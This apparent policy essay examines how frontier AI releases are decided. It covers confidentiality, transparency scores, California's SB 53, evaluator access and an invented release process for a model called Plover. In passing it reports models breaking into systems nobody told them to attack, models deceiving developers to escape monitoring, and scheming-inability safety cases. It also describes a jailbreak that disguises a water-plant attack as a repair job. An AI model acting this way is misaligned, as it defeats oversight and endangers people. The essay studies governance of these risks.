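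Release dates can move share prices. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). Anyone who learned early that the company's next model would be late could trade on the news, so Anthropic has a reason to keep the delay secret until it can tell all investors at once. The secret lasts only until the announcement, but a panel would have to deliberate before then. Such plans leak anyway. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the public learned that the government would approve GPT-5.6's early customers one by one from The Information's June 2026 report on a memo to OpenAI's staff.

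The risk of lawsuits affects what a company's staff write down as well as what the company publishes. If a memo about a model's dangers can become evidence in court, staff may stop writing such memos, and the company's leaders will then know less about those dangers. This is the best argument for giving such memos some legal protection. The risk can last for years, until existing lawsuits end and the deadline for filing new ones passes.

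California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says that nobody knows the full extent of the company's violations because of its "lack of transparency" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has been open about the Hugging Face breach and has published its own technical report and an independent one. No court has tested the allegations. Legal exposure is still the hardest of the five reasons to defend to the public, because a document that could lose the company a lawsuit may be one that a deliberator needs to read.

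### Who can see what

Access varies between companies and from one agreement to the next. The table describes the usual position at large American developers in late 2026.

| What a deliberator might want | Staff | External evaluators | Governments | Invited groups | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teams that work with it | Selected data, under contract | The public summary, or more by legal demand | The public summary | A summary, often vague |
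| Capability results | Most, except the most dangerous | Their own, and some of the company's | Their own, and reports that the law requires | What they see when trying the model | Selected results in the system card |
| Safeguard tests | Safety and security teams | Sometimes, but not always on the final version | AISI and CAISI, by agreement | Rarely | A summary without the methods of attack |
| Known failures | People close to the failure | Selected incident records | Some serious incidents, in confidence | Rarely, unless it affected them | What the company or reporters disclose |
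| Release plan | Executives and launch teams | Often only a deadline for their tests | Often, in the United States | Launch partners, in confidence | Nothing before the announcement, unless it leaks |
| Internal disagreement | Those who took part | Interviews with approved staff | Whistleblowers' reports and subpoenas | Almost never | Leaks, resignations and lawsuits |

Outsiders see least of the release plan and the internal disagreement, which are closest to the decision. Even under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, where the Model Behavior team had discussed its doubts about GPT-4o, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx also said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers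 worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team from Apollo Research, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Transluce, one of the evaluators, may get closer to the decision. It plans to run an eight-week study with OpenAI in early 2027 that would include information on how test results inform releases, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

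### How much developers publish

The most systematic evidence on public disclosure comes from an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models, also called foundation models, on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. One indicator is whether the developer names the outside bodies that evaluated the model before release. Another is whether any internal or external body reviews core issues before release.

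For *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Stanford CRFM researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports themselves, using AI agents to search for information and checking every item by hand.

Companies' average score on the transparency index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people used their models and the models' effects. xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them, according to Stanford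 HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from a change in what the index measures. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still treated this edition as the current one in October 2026, advised caution in comparing the years because the researchers had added new indicators. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, when it was still among the three highest scorers. Effort also affects the scores, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better. Anthropic did not write one, but it disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, as well as some things OpenAI did not.

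In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did. It still sells models, which casts doubt on the claim that trade secrets require so much silence. However, IBM is not racing to build the most capable model, so it may have less to lose from disclosure. The kind of customer also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on data, computing power and other inputs as the rest. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, because the market does not push companies strongly either way.

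The companies usually reported tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects that ability.

System cards have similar gaps. Ziosi and colleagues found that their use is uneven across the industry, and even a detailed card may not settle the question on which a release depends. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from getting help with dangerous cyberattacks. Government testers at AISI had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, in an earlier version. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside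 testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked all verified severe cyber jailbreaks. But AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

Disclosure of failures is rarer still. Only three of the 13 companies in the index regularly report incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

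### California's SB 53

The index's researchers finalised their scores before October 2025, so their results cannot show the effects of California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September that year. A year earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have created new liability for harm and required developers to build in a way to shut models down. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter approach that relies on disclosure.

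The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their published safety frameworks must cover, among other things, how they review risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

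A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a few other basic facts. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Releasing a model to a few partners counts as deployment, but giving an evaluator access mainly for testing does not.

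The law therefore gives the public something to read on launch day but no time to discuss it beforehand. It also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A summary of such risks would not have had to mention that the GPT-4o update flattered users.

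Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Fear of embarrassment or a lawsuit is not a permitted reason. But no official approves redactions in advance, so a developer that interprets "trade secret" too broadly may never have to defend its choice.

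Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Legislators first intended these assessments to be public. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

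Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the law's definitions of such an incident require that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophe occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify unless it involved such deception. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

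SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence an employee for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the employee each month on the investigation, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except those the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

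SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the amendments removed contractors from SB 53's protections altogether. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or evaluators such as METR, so it would give little help to an employee in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, where the company objected to contact with outsiders.

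*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven co-writers, defends the law's basic design. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The writers hope this evidence will ease a dilemma much like Collingridge's, between regulating too early and too late. The report argues that California's first choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape its policy for years. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, so the report's contributors now include people on both the company and state sides of the arrangement.

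The parts of California's design that rely on trusting companies are further along than the parts that verify what companies report. The Carnegie report itself says that the state needs stronger independent evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026 for independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. These are proposals, and the confidential reports remain the state's main source of information about models that companies use internally.

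### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators see more than the public, but they accept limits on what they can share. They set some of these limits themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only some METR staff may see. The limits that matter most for public debate are in evaluators' agreements with developers.

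METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies that build them. It wrote a private report for each company, as well as a public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies had no editorial control over the public report and received a draft a week before publication only as a notice. But each company could remove any non-public information about itself, and METR noted a removal only when it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore cannot tell where METR left out less important supporting details. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through the study, which gave all of them some leverage.

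OpenAI had more control over a review of its internal monitoring in July and August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary about ten weeks after the work ended. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators still published serious criticisms, but readers of the summary could not know whether it left out something worse.

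The terms that Apollo Research accepted in November are better on this point. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. thezvi notes that Transluce has less freedom because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

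The developer can also influence a report before anyone writes it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, contrasts this with Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". AI companies fear that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. This gives OpenAI some reason for caution and justifies rules about copying documents and changing jobs, but it does not explain why an evaluator should be unable to say that something is missing.

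### Deliberating under confidentiality

Some participants in a deliberation need only reach a sound conclusion. Others, such as a union representative or a member of a citizens' panel, also have to explain it to people who did not take part, and secrecy makes this much harder. For example, a panel might have to advise on a model that finds security flaws when the developer has an unpublished test in which the safeguards failed. If the test must stay secret, the panel's members cannot cite it to explain their advice.

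The panel's members could sign confidentiality agreements and read the full test. They would then be as well informed as the developer allowed, but a member who supported the release could tell a hospital's staff only that she had seen good reasons. If the hospital later suffered an attack, she could not defend her decision by explaining those reasons. The agreement should at least let members disclose how they voted, what they asked to see and whether they saw it. It should also set an end date for each kind of information, since there is little reason to keep a launch date, for example, secret for life.

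Secure viewing lets people read documents without taking copies. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, the company accompanied the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. This protects trade secrets well and may persuade a developer to show more, but it limits the readers' time and prevents them from getting help from colleagues outside. Mother Jones reported that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than people's. A panel of nurses and shopkeepers would find such a visit even harder, and would have no documents to show anyone afterwards.

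Panel members who read a redacted report can share everything they have read, so they can explain their conclusion completely. But the conclusion may be wrong, because the redactions may hide a failed test. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to describe what they removed. From a note such as "we have removed the method used in two successful attacks", the panel learns that the attacks succeeded, which is most of what it needs. A blank space gives the panel no such information, and an unmarked cut is worse because it can mislead.

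The panel could instead send its questions to a trusted reviewer who reads everything and reports only conclusions. METR did something similar for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR read the unredacted version, agreed with the assessment and commented publicly on the redactions. This works well for precise questions such as "Did anyone defeat the final safeguards, and has the developer repaired them?" Panel members can repeat the answer to outsiders, but neither group can check it, so both must rely on the reviewer's competence and independence.

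California is trying to make that independence easier to judge. Under laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, auditors who check AI systems' compliance with state law will have to register. They may not audit their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives January 2029 as the law's date for compulsory registration, though Newsom has ordered parts of the scheme to be implemented faster. Developers still do not have to hire an auditor, but under one of the laws an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm. That gives companies a reason to show auditors documents their lawyers would prefer to keep private.

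Delayed publication works well for information that needs to stay secret only for a time, such as a release date or an unrepaired flaw. Panel members can eventually give their full reasons, and knowing that the record will come out may make everyone more careful. But outsiders cannot correct a mistake before the launch. Reviews can be slow even when no launch is pending. METR, for example, published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. A company that has just had a bad launch will find reasons to delay publication, so the developer and panel should set the date at the start.

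A panel can avoid most secrets by debating types of release before any particular model exists. In May 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought together 17 experts who discussed, among other things, how governments might control the release of powerful generative models. The OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* records proposals such as giving regulators, researchers and advocacy groups access to a model before its release. Participants did not need a company's test results to discuss this. The summary names them but does not attribute views to them, so they could speak freely, but readers cannot see who argued for what. A public panel could publish its members' reasons in full.

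Such a panel might decide that a model able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems should go to defenders first, for at least 60 days. Anyone could read and dispute that rule. But somebody would still have to decide, using evidence the panel had not seen, whether the next model was that capable and whether its safeguards justified a shorter wait. A trusted reviewer could make that narrower judgement and publish the reasons once the flaws were repaired. Before the release, panel members could explain the rule but would have to rely on the reviewer for how it applied to the model.

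## One release taken through a full process

A panel can write a release rule in advance, and a reviewer can apply it to test results that the panel may not see, but they still need a timetable, documents and someone to decide. In the following invented example, a developer called Northmoor plans to train Plover, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Northmoor wants about 40 partners that defend important systems to have access first, and the public two months later. It will host the model and keep the weights. The guidance and the executive order that Northmoor follows are real.

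### Three sources for the design

Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, divides deliberation about an AI system into three stages. In the "coordinative space", policymakers and representatives of the other groups settle the scope, the deadlines, who will take part, what counts as evidence and what happens if they cannot agree, before anyone discusses the system's effects. In the "communicative space", a wider group discusses those effects and keeps a log of arguments and counter-arguments. This group consists of policymakers, affected people, experts whom the developer does not employ, the developer's staff, and interpreters, who explain the technology and help affected people express their views. In the "decision space", the people who set the rules apply them, after facilitators have checked that the discussion was fair and interpreters have checked that the log represents everyone.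 They publish the decision, their reasons and any remaining disagreements. Because the stages are separate, nobody can change the voting rule after seeing which side is likely to win.

Fourie wants participants to judge benefits as well as risks. They ask whether a system makes people more capable and whether people's circumstances let them use those capabilities. Plover might show a rural hospital 40 flaws in its software, but the hospital gains little if it has nobody to repair them. An attacker with the same model can find the same 40 flaws.

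Fourie wrote the framework for policymakers and doesn't report any trial of it. At Northmoor, executives take the policymakers' place and answer to shareholders instead of voters, so Northmoor gives outsiders half the votes.

How much of this process a release needs depends on the model and who will get it. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, varies its recommendations by capability and type of release. For a frontier model offered through an API or hosted service, it recommends that the developer write a "pre-systems card" before research begins, describing the planned data, tests and safety practices. It also recommends trying the model in limited settings before full release and giving external evaluators enough access, computing power and time.

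Partnership on AI's guidance for frontier models under closed development leaves out the pre-systems card, the separate external evaluation and the public report. This looks too lenient after the Hugging Face breach, so Northmoor follows the fuller list from the start. Partnership on AI also tells developers to revisit the guidance at each phase of a phased release, so Plover's public launch needs its own decision.

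The third source is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions of its use. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the decision-makers receive it. Everyone presumes the system is unsafe until they find the case convincing.

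The easiest argument is that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out that argument for cyberattacks, but Northmoor cannot use it because Plover is built to find flaws. It has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Adapted from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), its main claims are:

- Plover adds to the risk only by helping people carry out the kinds of attack that Northmoor has listed.
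- While the safeguards work, the risk from those attacks stays below a set limit, and Northmoor can correct the service within a month if the risk starts rising towards it.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as Plover is available.

Critics can now challenge each claim. The first claim is false if Plover breaks into systems that nobody told it to attack, as real models did during tests in 2026. Northmoor therefore needs a separate argument about Plover's own behaviour.

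*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers countered with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

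The reviewers also could not tell what counted as severe harm, which tools were part of the "model" the case covered, or whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case in its release decision. Northmoor has to settle these points before its own reviewers begin.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases may create a false sense of safety because they cannot rule out unknown risks. AI can now write a coherent case that nobody at the company really understands. To guard against this, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers show they can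 explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and that they list what they do not understand. The paper describes tests of these abilities, but they have not yet been tried. Northmoor will ask each voter for a one-page statement of this kind.

### The calendar

Northmoor starts Plover's safety case before training because, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains, a safety case in other industries accompanies a system throughout its life. The decision group has six voting members: the chief executive, the heads of safety and security, an independent security expert, and two members of a public panel. The panel has 24 members, some chosen at random and others nominated by groups such as small hospitals.

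| 2027 | Who takes part | What they receive | Question | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Heads of training, safety and security; the board's safety committee | Forecasts from smaller models; planned data and tests | Should we train Plover, and what would make us stop? | Pre-systems card; outline of the safety case |
| 1–26 February | Decision group; a facilitator | The card, the outline and a draft rule | Who decides, and on what evidence? | Terms of reference; list of participants; signed decision rule |
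| March to mid-May | Training staff; external evaluator; National Security Agency (NSA) | Checkpoints and early cyber results | Is Plover stronger than forecast, and does the federal order cover it? | New forecast; the NSA's answer |
| 17 May | Heads of safety and security | Tests of behaviour and containment | May staff and agents use Plover? | Written permission, with limits |
| 24 May–25 June | Safety staff; external evaluator | Plover with and without safeguards | What can it do, and do the safeguards hold? | Separate test reports; full safety case |
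| 28 June–23 July | Four outside reviewers | The case, its evidence and a description of the whole system | What would make this argument fail? | List of doubts, with Northmoor's answers |
| 30 July | Decision group | All the reports | Is Plover ready for federal review? | Frozen version; proposed partners |
| 2–31 August | Federal agencies | The frozen version and the proposed partners | Which systems are exposed, and who should get Plover first? | Confidential findings; agreed partners |
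| 9–20 August | Panel, experts, staff and interpreters | A briefing in plain language | Which risks are worth taking, and for whom? | Argument log; recommendations |
| 31 August | Decision group | Findings, log and dissents | Do partners get Plover? | Decision record |
| 1 September–25 October | Partners; external evaluator; panel | Plover for partners; the public version for the evaluator; both sets of results for the panel | Can owners repair the flaws, and do the public safeguards hold? | Flaw reports; test results; panel's advice |
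| 26 October | Decision group | Those results and any dissents | Does everyone get Plover? | Decision record; public report |
| From 2 November | Incident staff; evaluator; panel | Data on use and incidents | Continue, restrict, suspend or retire? | Reviews after 2 weeks, 30 days and 90 days |

The review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months. Four people working full time can do roughly as much in four weeks, though with less time for background reading. The panel meets during the federal review because its members work from documents and do not need the model, so their August discussion does not lengthen the schedule.

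Partners start on 1 September and send the flaws they find to the software's owners. They can also report flaws through the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set up, which checks them and coordinates repairs. Two months gives the owners a head start, but many will need longer.

After the public launch, Northmoor has to act before the risk reaches its limit, because a correction can take up to a month. Suppose the estimated risk is at 70% of the limit and rising by 10 percentage points a week. It will reach the limit in three weeks, so Northmoor must begin the correction now. In Partnership on AI's terms, Northmoor can restrict Plover to fewer uses, suspend it while staff repair it, or retire it permanently.

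### What must finish before 2 August

Under the order in the Federal Register, the review begins 30 days before the release to partners, which is 2 August for a partner launch on 1 September. Northmoor asks the NSA in the spring whether the order covers Plover, because if it waited until July, the answer might arrive after that date.

Northmoor has to freeze the release version by 30 July so that the agencies and the partners get the same model. The order does not specify whether changing the model starts a new 30-day period. Northmoor's policy after a change is to repeat the important tests and offer the agencies a new period.

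Before the 30 days begin, Northmoor also has to finish all tests that require staff to run the model. According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays Axios's unnamed sources, the framework limits employees' use of a new model during that period. The framework is unpublished, so Northmoor cannot check this and plans as if it were true.

The outside reviewers must have finished reviewing the safety case, since a serious doubt could send Plover back to training. The proposed list of partners, with published selection criteria, must also be ready for the agencies to discuss. The order does not define "trusted partners". Northmoor assumes that the external evaluator, which had access to Plover in May, is not one of them, and asks the government to confirm this.

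### The decision rule

Northmoor publishes its rule in February, before there are any results to defend. These findings stop a release until Northmoor repairs the problem and an independent tester confirms the repair:

- Plover has acted on a system that it had no permission to touch.
- A tester finds a way around the safeguards that works on at least half of a preset list of dangerous requests.
- The outside reviewers raise a doubt that could overturn the safety case, and Northmoor cannot answer it.
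- The evaluator tested a different version from the one that Northmoor would release.

These findings restrict the public launch to customers whose identity Northmoor has checked:

- Attackers could plausibly get past the public safeguards in more than 1% of attempts. Above 5%, the launch stops.
- Owners have repairs for fewer than 80% of the serious flaws that partners reported.
- The panel identifies a group that faces serious harm and has no protection yet.

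If nothing on either list applies, the release goes ahead on its planned date. The group decides by majority whether a finding fits the lists and what to do about anything the lists don't cover. It can add restrictions but not waive them, and any change to the rule applies only to the next model. If a federal finding is classified, a director with security clearance reads it and tells the group only which list item it triggers.

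The chair of the board's safety committee, who owns no shares and has no other vote, breaks a tie within three working days. If the chair does not act, Plover is not released, in line with the presumption behind safety cases. Any voter or staff reviewer may file a one-page dissent, which the chief executive must answer before the vote. Northmoor publishes a summary of the decision record, including dissents, at launch and releases the full text after 90 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

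"Plausibly" in the 1% limit refers to the upper end of the estimate at 95% confidence, not the measured rate. This builds in a safety margin, which the EU's Code of Practice requires. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Northmoor therefore suspends an account after three blocked attempts, which cuts the chance to about 3% per account. An attacker can still improve the odds by using many accounts, so the overall chance of success depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

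### An awkward finding

On 14 October the external evaluator reports on the public version. Its testers made 400 attempts to get help with a serious attack, and two succeeded. In both, the testers had described an attack on a water plant's controller as a repair job.

The measured rate is 0.5%, half the limit. The upper end of the estimate is the rate *p* at which 400 attempts would produce two or fewer successes only 5% of the time:

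$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{400}{k}p^k(1-p)^{400-k}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 1.6\%$$

The upper estimate falls between 1% and 5%, so the rule restricts the launch. Northmoor's sales staff object that the measured rate is acceptable, that engineers have already repaired the weakness, and that a rival has just launched a similar model with weaker safeguards. These objections don't change the result, because the rule uses the upper estimate, a repair counts only after an independent retest, and a rival's launch is not on either list.

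The two panel members and the independent expert think the rule should stop the launch altogether, because the repair-job disguise might work on many kinds of request. The three executives disagree, and on 26 October the vote is tied. The chair asks the evaluator to try the disguise on all ten requests on the preset list. It works on one, well short of half, so on 29 October the chair chooses the restricted launch.

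Two people file dissents. The independent expert argues that 1% is too high because attackers can open several accounts, and the chief executive agrees to reconsider the limit for the next model. A panel member who manages computers for a group of clinics writes that identity checks will shut out small clinics that lack the right paperwork. Northmoor responds by letting existing partners vouch for those clinics.

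Plover goes to identity-checked customers on 2 November. To bring the upper estimate of the success rate below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 attempts with no successes, or 473 with only one. It makes 400 attempts on the repaired version, including new variations of the disguise, and none succeeds. The upper estimate is now about 0.75%, and Plover opens to everyone on 23 November, three weeks late.

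This outcome meets the test of responsiveness. But the calculation is less certain than it looks, because it treats attempts as independent samples of what attackers will do. Attackers share methods that work, so one success can quickly lead to thousands more.

### What each position would change

Northmoor's process combines the four positions on who should decide. A supporter of any one of them would change it.

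| Position | Change to the process | Time | Disclosure | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the developer | No outside votes, outside review of the safety case or federal review | Partners get Plover on 28 June, 65 days sooner | Least: the public sees what Northmoor chooses or the law requires | Outsiders must trust a company that profits from release |
| Testers and governments | No release without their agreement | Depends on the length of the review | Officials see much more, the public little more | An independent judge, but one that officials could use for political ends |
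| Affected people and the public | No release without a majority of the panel | None if the panel agrees; perhaps a month if it asks for more evidence | The panel needs test results that Northmoor would prefer to keep secret | Stronger on acceptable risk, though 24 people cannot speak for everyone |
| Learn from use | Ten partners start early; the public gets Plover in several steps | First partners on 2 August, 30 days sooner; some users wait longer | Partners' incident reports become the main evidence | People whom a mistake harms never agreed to the trial |

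Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days in the draft order to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. If the review began on 2 August, partners would get Plover on 31 October under the 90-day limit, or on 16 August if it were cut to 14 days. A government veto would need a new law.

Officials' role in choosing partners makes the process less legitimate, even without a veto. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Northmoor's published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot but could not prevent it.

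To begin the release with ten partners on 2 August, Northmoor would have to give the agencies access on 3 July, while outside reviewers were still examining the safety case. The reviewers might then raise a serious doubt halfway through the federal review. Learning from use also suits the partner stage better than the public launch, because partners can report flaws privately, while a public launch gives access to attackers who will exploit them.

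The process as designed takes Plover from internal use to partners in 107 days. Anthropic took 42 days with Mythos Preview. Northmoor could save perhaps three weeks by starting the outside review during testing, but the reviewers would have to criticise an unfinished argument. For frequent releases, it could keep the panel and the rule, and use the full process only for a much more capable model.

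### Steps without a known precedent

Parts of the calendar resemble what companies and governments already do. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners first, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. CNA reported that the board committees planned under the American accord on super intelligence will be independent. However, they will review compliance with the accord, which is a different job from breaking a tie over a launch.

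Four steps have no known precedent at a frontier developer:

- Outsiders have half the votes on whether to release a model.
- The developer signs a rule for that model before training and cannot waive it once the results arrive.
- An unanswered doubt from outside reviewers of the safety case stops the launch.
- Each voter states in writing what they do and do not understand about the case.

The written statements would be the easiest to try, because they take each voter a few hours and reveal no secrets if the company keeps them private. The outside votes would be the hardest, because Northmoor's directors would remain responsible to shareholders for a launch that outsiders had helped to block. BigScience let a large group shape BLOOM's release, but it had no investors. Northmoor would also need to ask whether the federal framework lets it tell a public panel that a review is under way, because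 the published order does not settle this.
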